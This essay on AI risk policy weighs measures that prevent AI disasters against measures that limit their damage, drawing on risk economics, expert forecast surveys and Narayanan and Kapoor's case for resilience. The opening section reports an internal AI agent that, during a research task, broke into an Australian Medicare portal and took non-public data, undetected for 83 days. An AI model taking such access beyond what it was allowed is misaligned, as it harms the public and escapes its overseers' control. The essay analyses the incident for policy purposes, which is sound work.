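# Limiting the damage of AI failures or preventing them: what people with different risk forecasts can agree on

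## Preventing an AI failure and limiting its damage: the distinction

Some AI safety measures make a disaster less likely, such as trying to build systems that behave as their designers intend and testing them before release. Other measures reduce the harm if a disaster happens anyway. For example, operators keep backups, security teams watch for intruders, and governments store vaccines. Experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more, but a common claim is that they can still agree on limiting the damage. Testing that claim requires knowing which measures count as limiting damage, which isn't always obvious.

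In June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using an internal AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Then, between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This was the first publicly reported breach of a government website by an AI agent, according to The Irish Times' *Could the Australian health service website hack happen here?* (2026).

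The safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models might have stopped the break-in, but the agent lacked them. The portal also had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. If Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had found and fixed the flaw in May, the agent could not have got in that way.

The measures that mattered once the agent was in were slow. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back over billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a routine sweep. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The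 prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly criticised OpenAI's response, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

The delay seems to have caused little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. But an agent trying to cause damage could have caused a lot in 83 days.

Some measures that limit damage have to be arranged long before anything goes wrong. For example, keeping patient records off a statistics server does not keep an intruder out, but it limits what the intruder can take. So when a measure is put in place does not determine whether it prevents a failure or limits the damage.

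### Probability times severity

A *loss event* is the particular bad event whose probability and severity are under discussion. A *probability-reducing measure*, or *prevention*, makes the loss event less likely, while a *consequence-reducing measure*, or *damage limitation*, makes it less harmful if it happens. Damage limitation includes *containment*, which stops an incident already under way from spreading, and *recovery*, which restores essential functions and human control over them afterwards.

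In the simplest case, expected loss is probability times severity:

expected loss = p × L

Hospitals now have to plan for unauthorised AI agents, which *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes as a new kind of security problem for them. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance of a serious break-in next year and would lose $5 million if it happened (the numbers are invented). Its expected loss is $500,000. Better access controls that halve the probability would cut that to $250,000, and so would better backups that halve the severity. Both together would cut it to $125,000, so whichever measure the hospital buys second saves half as much as the first.

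The two purchases have the same expected value, but they leave the hospital with different risks. With the access controls, a hospital that suffers a break-in still loses the full $5 million. With the backups, break-ins are as frequent as before, but each one costs $2.5 million. People who dislike risk may care about that difference, and economists have worked out in some detail when they do.

The standard economic model adds diminishing returns. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich write the probability of loss as p(x), where x is the effort spent on prevention, and the size of the loss as L(y), where y is the effort spent on limiting damage. Both fall as effort rises, but each further unit of effort achieves less than the last. If p₀ and L₀ are the probability and size of the loss before any effort, the expected loss is p(x) × L₀ for someone who only prevents and p₀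 × L(y) for someone who only limits damage. Each also bears the cost of their effort, whether or not the loss happens.

Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, studies a decision-maker who can set probability and severity separately, and assumes that neither can reach zero. For a cyberattack, Chong counts firewalls, access controls, staff training against phishing and the monitoring of individual machines as prevention, and backups, disaster recovery and incident response as ways to limit the damage. For a flood, barriers and sealed doors keep the water out, while moving the electrical equipment upstairs reduces the damage when water gets in.

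A single L greatly simplifies the losses people have in mind for AI, which range from a breached portal to the death of everyone. Expected loss is a sum over all of these outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) point out in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that catastrophes tend to have "fat-tailed" distributions, meaning that one may be far worse than the typical case. A measure can therefore greatly reduce ordinary losses without reducing extreme ones. For example, offline backups will protect a hospital from most intruders but won't help a country whose power grid has been down for months. Anyone who calls a measure consequence-reducing should specify which consequences it reduces.

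### Where the distinction comes from

The economic version of this distinction goes back to *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), in which Ehrlich and Becker studied what people do about a risk besides buying insurance. They used "self-protection" for spending that lowers the probability of a loss, such as buying stronger locks, and "self-insurance" for spending that lowers its size, such as installing a sprinkler system.

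The names fit what each does to a person's wealth. Self-insurance works much like an insurance policy, because the buyer gives up some money in good times to have more in bad times. Ehrlich and Becker found that people therefore treat self-insurance and insurance as substitutes, so they put in more sprinklers when insurance gets more expensive. Self-protection makes the good outcome more likely but leaves the buyer slightly poorer in every outcome. Somewhat surprisingly, they found that having insurance can make people spend more on this kind of prevention.

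In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) applied the two concepts to national security because a whole country can seldom buy insurance against a disaster. A country in that position is a closer match to the AI case than a householder choosing locks.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), contrasted anticipation, the attempt to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. In his account, anticipation works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen, while resilience draws on general resources such as money, skill and spare capacity, which are useful against dangers that nobody foresaw. This distinction differs from the one between reducing a danger's probability and reducing its severity. A stockpile of vaccine against one named virus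 limits damage in Ehrlich and Becker's sense, but it is useless unless someone guessed the right virus.

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens later sorted the ways of governing a new technology by timing. Risk analysis (estimating the danger and regulating to match) and precaution (holding back while the danger is unclear) come before harm. Liability (making whoever caused the harm pay) and resilience come after it. The division isn't clean, though, because a society has to do most of the work of becoming resilient before a shock.

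Viscusi and Zeckhauser distinguish policies that prevent a catastrophe entirely, reduce its likelihood, minimise its consequences, or merely spread its cost over more people. The two-way split between prevention and damage limitation leaves out the last kind. Ordinary insurance spreads the cost of a loss, which makes it easier for the victim to bear but doesn't reduce the total, so it shouldn't count as damage limitation just because it pays out afterwards.

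### The label depends on the loss event

Economists noticed early that many measures both prevent harm and limit it. Courbage and colleagues give the example of good brakes, which make a car crash less likely and also less severe, because the car is moving more slowly on impact. Economists call this "self-insurance-cum-protection".

Preventing a failure is harder to distinguish from limiting its damage in AI policy than it is with brakes. Everybody agrees that the loss event for brakes is the crash, but an AI disaster is a chain of events, and people mean different events in that chain when they talk about "the risk".

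Whether screening DNA orders counts as prevention depends on how the loss event is defined. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and screening means checking each order for dangerous genetic sequences before filling it. The fear is that an AI system might help an amateur design a pathogen, and that the amateur would then need to buy the parts. If the loss event is an epidemic, screening is prevention. If it is the spread of an AI system able to design pathogens, it has already happened by the time anyone places an order, so screening limits the damage.

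Some invented numbers show how complete the switch is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a system comes into wide use, a 2% chance that, if it does, someone uses it to start an epidemic, and that the epidemic would kill one million people. Ignoring epidemics from other sources, expected deaths are 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. If screening halves the 2%, expected deaths fall to 5,000.

If the loss event is the start of the chain (the system is in wide use), its probability is still 50%, and screening reduces its severity from 20,000 expected deaths to 10,000, which is pure damage limitation. If the loss event is the end of the chain (an epidemic), screening reduces its probability from 1% to 0.5%, and its severity is still a million deaths, which is pure prevention. The screening, its cost and the 5,000 lives it saves in expectation are the same in both descriptions.

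Monitoring is also hard to classify as either prevention or damage limitation. Chong classifies the monitoring of individual machines as prevention, which is reasonable if an alert arrives in time to block an attack. OpenAI's review of old runs found the Medicare breach weeks after it happened, so it could only help with the response. If a developer monitors a model during training, finds a dangerous ability and retrains the model, that is prevention. The repair of the Medicare portal came far too late to limit the June breach, but it counts as prevention against future intruders.

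The word "resilience" is ambiguous in this way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines resilience as a society's capacity to resist shocks, absorb those that get through, recover from them and adapt afterwards. The "resist" category covers measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs, so the definition includes a fair amount of prevention. DNA screening, the search for software flaws and outside audits of AI systems before deployment all belong in this category. Automatic shutdown of infected computers falls under "absorb", offline backups under "recover", and incident reporting under "adapt". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

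Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic AI risk, use the word just as broadly. They mean both making harm less severe and making it less likely when a shock occurs. A shock might be the theft of a company's model, or the release of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. All of this limits damage if the shock is treated as the loss event, but making harm less likely counts as prevention if the loss event is the harm itself.

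The choice of loss event matters because advocates can easily use it to favour their own side. Someone who wants to show that everybody supports damage limitation can pick an event near the start of the chain, so that patching, screening and shutdown plans all count as damage limitation. An opponent can pick one near the end and cite support for the same measures as evidence that prevention is popular.

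The choice also affects the forecasts. Two people may agree that a dangerous system will probably exist within twenty years but differ a hundredfold on how likely it is to kill many people, because one expects the defences to hold. Or they may disagree about whether such a system is possible at all. The question "How likely is an AI disaster?" means something different in each case, and a measure that appeals to both sides of one disagreement may not appeal to both sides of the other.

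### Ten measures under two loss events

The table classifies ten common proposals under two loss events. The first, *a dangerous system exists*, occurs when someone has built an AI system whose abilities and behaviour together make mass harm a real possibility, whether through its own actions or a user's. The second, *many people are harmed*, occurs when deaths, injuries or loss of essential services begin.

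| Measure | Loss event: a dangerous system exists | Loss event: many people are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research (making AI systems pursue what their designers intend) | Prevention | Prevention |
| Pre-release testing | Mostly consequence-reducing: the system exists by the time anyone tests it, and testing keeps it out of wider use | Prevention |
| Licensing of AI developers | Prevention, if a refused licence stops the training | Prevention |
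| A pause in development | Prevention, for as long as it lasts | Prevention |
| Incident reporting | Both: it speeds up the response to the present system and helps developers avoid building another | Both: it helps to contain the present harm and to avoid a repeat |
| Shutdown plans | Consequence-reducing | Prevention if the shutdown comes in time, otherwise consequence-reducing |
| Software patching | Consequence-reducing | Prevention |
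| DNA-order screening | Consequence-reducing | Prevention |
| Food and power reserves | Consequence-reducing | Consequence-reducing |
| Liability | Prevention as a deterrent; compensation only spreads the cost | Prevention as a deterrent; compensation only spreads the cost |

Four of the ten measures (testing, shutdown plans, patching and DNA screening) count as prevention under one loss event and as damage limitation under the other. Alignment research, licensing and a pause are prevention under both. Incident reporting does some of each under both. Only food and power reserves purely limit damage under both, and only if a long blackout counts as harm in itself. Someone who counts only deaths could classify the reserves as prevention, because they prevent deaths.

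Some of these classifications are debatable. Testing would count as prevention if its results regularly led developers to abandon a line of research. A pause might also limit damage if governments used the time to strengthen their defences.

Liability is also hard to classify, because it works both before and after a failure. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a motive to be careful, which is prevention. The payment comes afterwards and helps the victims financially. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that money cannot make up for a death, and conclude that for such losses the emphasis should be on deterring whoever creates the risk. In a disaster that kills many people, then, liability would help mainly by deterring companies beforehand. That deterrence would have to work on companies that may not have enough money to pay, or may not expect to still exist when payment is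 due.

The table sorts measures by their intended effect, which they may not achieve. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most resilience measures are in an AI context.

### A weak and a strong version of the claim

The claim that people with different forecasts can agree on damage limitation has two versions, and its supporters do not always say which they mean.

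The weak version of the claim is that people with different forecasts all accept measures that limit the damage of an AI failure. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in five would both judge such a measure worth its cost. Accepting a measure in this sense means more than not objecting to it. Hardly anyone objects to emergency food stores, for example, but people accept them only if they would pay for them, or want their government to, when the money could be spent on something else.

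The strong version of the claim is that people with different forecasts accept measures that limit the damage of AI failures more widely than they accept prevention. This version would matter most to a government with limited time and money, since it implies that a coalition is easier to build around limiting damage than around prevention.

Either version can be true without the other. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of optimists and 80% of pessimists support software patching, and that the same share of each group supports pre-release testing. Under the second loss event in the table, patching and testing are both prevention, so the survey tests neither version. Under the first, both limit damage, so the survey supports the weak version but doesn't test the strong one, because there is no preventive measure to compare. If alignment research, which is prevention, also got 80% support from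 both groups, the survey would still support the weak version, but the strong version would be wrong because prevention would be just as popular.

Or suppose that 55% of the optimists and 90% of the pessimists support food reserves, while 20% of the optimists and 90% of the pessimists support a pause. The strong version holds, because reserves have wider support than a pause. But the weak version fails, because it requires general acceptance and nearly half of the optimists reject reserves.

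That last comparison has another flaw, which is easy to miss in real debates. A pause is expensive and stops companies from doing what they want, while patching is comparatively cheap, restricts hardly anyone, and protects against ordinary criminals even if no AI disaster ever comes. (A benefit that does not depend on a disaster being likely is called a *co-benefit*.) People with low forecasts may therefore prefer patching to a pause simply because it is cheap and voluntary, and not because of their views on probability or severity.

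A fairer test would compare measures that cost about the same and restrict people about as much. Research grants for alignment are prevention, and they restrict nobody. Storing a year's food for a whole country limits damage, and it would be very expensive. If both optimists and pessimists would fund the grants but only pessimists would pay for the food, that would count against the strong version, even if patching were popular and a pause unpopular.

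## How far apart the risk forecasts are

Forecasts of AI disaster differ most for the largest disasters and much less for smaller ones. Some of the newest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts make forecasts about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also questions members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments).

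One question in wave 9 of the survey (19 May to 10 June 2026) was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
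| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about risk therefore comes from different expectations about how fast AI will progress. Two experts who accept every number in the table will still give risk forecasts for this century that differ fivefold if one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

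The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

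Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The average for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. These forecasts look far more alarming at first than that of LEAP's median expert, who gave at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

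Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy, whereas a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people. LEAP's smaller event also uses the $100 billion threshold. Its forecast for that event is a 62% chance by 2050, with a one-in-four chance that the event comes by 2031 if it comes at all. That works out at roughly 16% by 2031, which looks similar to the result from Saeri and colleagues.

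### The spread within each group

Two groups can have similar median forecasts even when many people within each group disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the panel's experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come.

Forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 varied widely in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the quartiles in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 0.25% or less, the median was 3%, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, their upper quartile was 1%, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to see on a graph.

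The AI experts disagree among themselves by more than the typical expert disagrees with the typical superforecaster. The medians of the two groups differ by a factor of about eight, while the experts' upper and lower quartiles differ by a factor of 48, and half of the experts were at or beyond those quartiles. It is therefore misleading to describe the dispute as one between worried AI experts and relaxed forecasters.

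### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament also tested whether debate would narrow the disagreement. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss the questions, but neither side changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic, in a project it wrote up as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", the questions whose answers, due by about 2030, would most change their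 minds.

At the start, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, still more than a hundredfold apart. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not credit the arguments for the change.

The institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The one-point figure is a prediction about 2030. It is small partly because the two groups were unsure about different things. The worried participants mostly wanted to know how alignment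 research would go, whereas the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would appear or an AI system would actually seek power.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median forecast of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected the world to go on changing slowly and doubted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species, humans included, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

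The groups were much closer when forecasting over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The worried group's median forecast was a 40% chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' median was 30%. Much of the hundredfold gap is therefore about timing, which still matters to governments because they have to decide what to do this decade.

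The results from these 22 people may not generalize. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so their views are further apart than those of typical experts. The worried participants were referred by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. But the larger tournament had the same outcome. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when a question is about a future so distant that nobody will soon prove them wrong.

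### A laboratory trial narrowed the range

If that explanation is right, people should converge more readily on questions where evidence arrives quickly. A randomised trial run in 2025 by the nonprofit Active Site fits this. It tested whether AI chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that included growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. Some could use only the internet, while the others also had chatbots.

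In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the outcome. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the chatbot group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

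The forecasters had also estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the quartiles were 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold spread. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower.

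It is unclear how much of this the trial caused. The forecasters saw the results and their colleagues' forecasts together, so some may have just moved closer to what others had predicted. Twelve of the original 77 did not return, which could also have changed the range. In the first survey, even the people who had best predicted the laboratory trial's results were about as divided over the outbreak as everyone else.

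Still, unlike the participants in the 2023 project, the laboratory forecasters had a measured result that bore on one particular route to disaster within three years. The sceptics in 2023 had said that demonstrations would move them more than theory, and this trial was a demonstration, although a reassuring one. A worrying result would presumably have moved people too. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the chatbot group succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

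### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probability estimates of existential risk. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases or a reliable model. Car insurers, for example, use the accident records of similar drivers. Such a set of comparable cases is called a reference class, and human extinction caused by AI has none because nothing like it has happened. Scientists can model how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small ones they have observed, but nobody has a comparable model of how technology and government will develop. So forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider guesswork.

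Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whether to trust a forecaster's estimates of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

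Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus and formerly at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Hickman points out that everybody makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers end up using words like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers also let people say in advance what would change their minds. In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. A cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day might move the first person to one in a thousand but the second only to 10.2%, because the second already expected such an attack.

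The first person's numbers are inconsistent. Hickman supposes that this person gave the attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk alone contributes one in 100,000 to the overall forecast, which is ten times the stated one in a million. This is a flaw in the example, but it supports the argument, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had just said "negligible".

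Hickman also argues that forecasts show over time whose picture of AI is accurate. The early evidence on this favours Narayanan and Kapoor. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament and found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%, but it did reach that level. The experts were less wrong about the speed of AI progress, but that doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

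Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggest replacing single probabilities with ranges because most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than chance. If one face of a die has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and giving both figures shows how much is unknown. A government would still have to decide which end of the range to plan for.

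Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for extinction, because nobody has shown that a forecast of 20% deserves more trust than one of 0.12%, or the reverse. It is much weaker for events that have precedents or that researchers can break into testable steps. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and Narayanan co-authored the LEAP paper. Forecasts can also help compare policies. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risk, the expert estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when the question assumed certain safeguards.

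### Acting without agreement

Governments often adopt one side's view on disputed questions, and they could do the same with AI risk forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that agrees can wait for evidence or look for measures that people will support whatever their forecast.

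Waiting for evidence makes sense when a trial can settle a question within months, as in the laboratory study. For existential risk it seems a poor plan, because the 2023 participants expected to learn little by 2030 and because some of the most convincing evidence would itself be a disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that fit a range of forecasts and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks what range they have in mind. This matters because a policy that satisfies everyone who puts the risk between 0.01% and 1% may seem far too weak to someone who puts it at 20%.

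The prospects for agreement are better for smaller disasters. Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion differ by a factor of only about 1.1, and the public's forecast is half the superforecasters'. Limiting the damage also helps most in these disasters. If an AI-driven fault takes down a hospital network or part of a power grid, engineers can isolate it, switch to manual controls and restore the system from backups, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to recover. But people who fear extinction could support all of these preparations and still think the main danger remained.

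## The case for putting damage limitation first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on how dangerous AI is, so they want governments to choose policies that do not depend on the answer. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay making this case, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet. It may transform society, but this will take decades, and people can stay in control of it. They reject the idea that AI will become a superintelligence, so much more capable than people that nobody could restrain it.

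Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely on resilience instead of nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers, controlling exports or banning open-weight models. It is only one kind of prevention. They don't object to alignment research, though they expect less from it than many AI safety researchers do.

### Why a compromise won't work

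Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be a mistake for a government to compromise between advisers who disagree about AI risk, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. A policy halfway between the two could fail against both. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands, where governments can watch it, makes sense if the danger is a superintelligence. But if the danger is people using AI for terrorism, cyberwar or ordinary exploitation, concentrating it gives a few companies more power and leaves everybody else with weaker defences.

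Cost-benefit analysis doesn't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the probabilities, and they point out that the other numbers in the calculation are just as uncertain. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any restriction, including a halt to AI development. At 0.01%, the figure is 800,000, so people who disagree a hundredfold about the probability also disagree a hundredfold about how much to sacrifice. Anyone who also counts the people who would never be born can make either figure as large as they like. Nobody knows how much a restriction would reduce the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it might increase the risk instead.

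One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, objected by asking how they can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also asked why they call for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but don't also call for policies that do some good if it is high.

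The essay's partial answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so only people who call for a ban have to justify their risk estimates. But this is a political principle rather than a finding about AI, and the case against restriction is only as strong as that principle.

### Restrictions need reasons that people can accept

One argument for putting damage limitation first is that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, requiring AI developers to have a licence differs from giving a grant for cyberdefence, even if both would save the same number of lives. The licence requirement restricts what developers may do, so the government owes them a reason they could accept.

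Narayanan and Kapoor see signs that this matters in practice. When California debated an AI safety bill in 2024, some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, and others were scholars and advocates of technological progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of these scholars and advocates objected mainly because they thought the government was overstepping its authority by acting on premises they did not share.

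The principle can't rule out every restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't want it to. They say governments must regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they appear, and they approve of the "circuit breakers" that curbed automated trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. But the crash had already happened, so nobody could reasonably deny that one was possible. The principle is most likely to rule out measures against a disaster that has never occurred, which are the measures pessimists care about most.

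### Defences that work against any attacker

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if agreement is impossible, policymakers should look for measures that people with very different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They think resilience meets both standards because most of its defences are "downstream" of the AI model, at the places where an attack would do its damage.

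Phishing is their main example. An attacker finds an employee on social media, has a chatbot write a convincing email, and uses the reply to steal a password. The chatbot only writes the email, so it lacks the information to distinguish fraud from marketing. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps. A chatbot that refused every such request would be useless to honest people. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training work better than refusals, whether the email came from a person, a chatbot or an AI agent that nobody controls.

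This last point is the most persuasive part of the argument. A government can strengthen its power grid against intruders without deciding whether the intruder will be a criminal gang or a misaligned AI system (one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user). But it does have to assume that the intruder will be weak enough for the defences to hold. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects that assumption. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and will become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do irrelevant.

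### Four kinds of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four categories. The names in the table are paraphrases.

| Category | Examples | Effect if AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helpful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation, public education about AI | Still helpful |
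| Direct defences | Early-warning systems, defences against known risks, reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, incentives for software developers to use AI defensively | Still helpful |
| Spreading AI and the power to regulate it | Open models, competition between companies, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | May make the AI harder to control |

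They call everything outside the last row "no regret" policy and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, says that common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. By then they were already working on a joint statement with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

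Some of these policies don't deserve the name "no regret". People disagree fiercely about what a fair labour market is, for reasons unrelated to AI, and any policy that costs money can cause regret. Many of the policies also have little to do with limiting damage. Whistleblower protection and transparency rules mostly help to stop a company from doing something dangerous, so they count as prevention if the loss event is harm to the public. Optimists and pessimists could therefore agree on the whole list without agreeing on damage limitation itself.

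Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the policies in the last row, including open models, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these policies cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. This seems to conflict with their own standard that a policy should be at least harmless if its assumptions are wrong. Changing course would also be difficult because, although a government can merge its regulators again, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

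### The case against nonproliferation

Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or something similarly hard to obtain. Even so, stopping their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would be much harder to contain, because the main techniques are public and AI requires no material as hard to obtain as uranium. Advanced chips come closest, and the United States restricts their export. But Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the public can already use models at most a few months behind the best.

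Training also keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every year (the numbers are invented). After seven years it would cost less than $1 million. A regulator that began by watching a handful of companies would then have to watch thousands of firms and universities and inspect ever smaller data centres, and criminals would not apply for a licence. The government would have to make the policy harsher every year to keep it working.

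Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if a government managed to restrict the best models to a few approved companies, doing so would create single points of failure. If most applications ran on those companies' models, a flaw in one model would affect everything built on it. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms targeted Microsoft Windows because so many machines ran it. Safety research would also suffer, since only the approved companies' own staff could study the best models closely.

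The restriction might also fail all at once. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, Narayanan argues that nonproliferation makes shocks much more sudden when they occur. Defenders have time to adapt when a capability spreads gradually, because they meet weak attacks before strong ones. But hospitals and power companies have little reason to prepare for a capability that a government is holding back. If somebody then leaks the model, or finds a much cheaper way to train one, these organisations face the full capability with their old defences.

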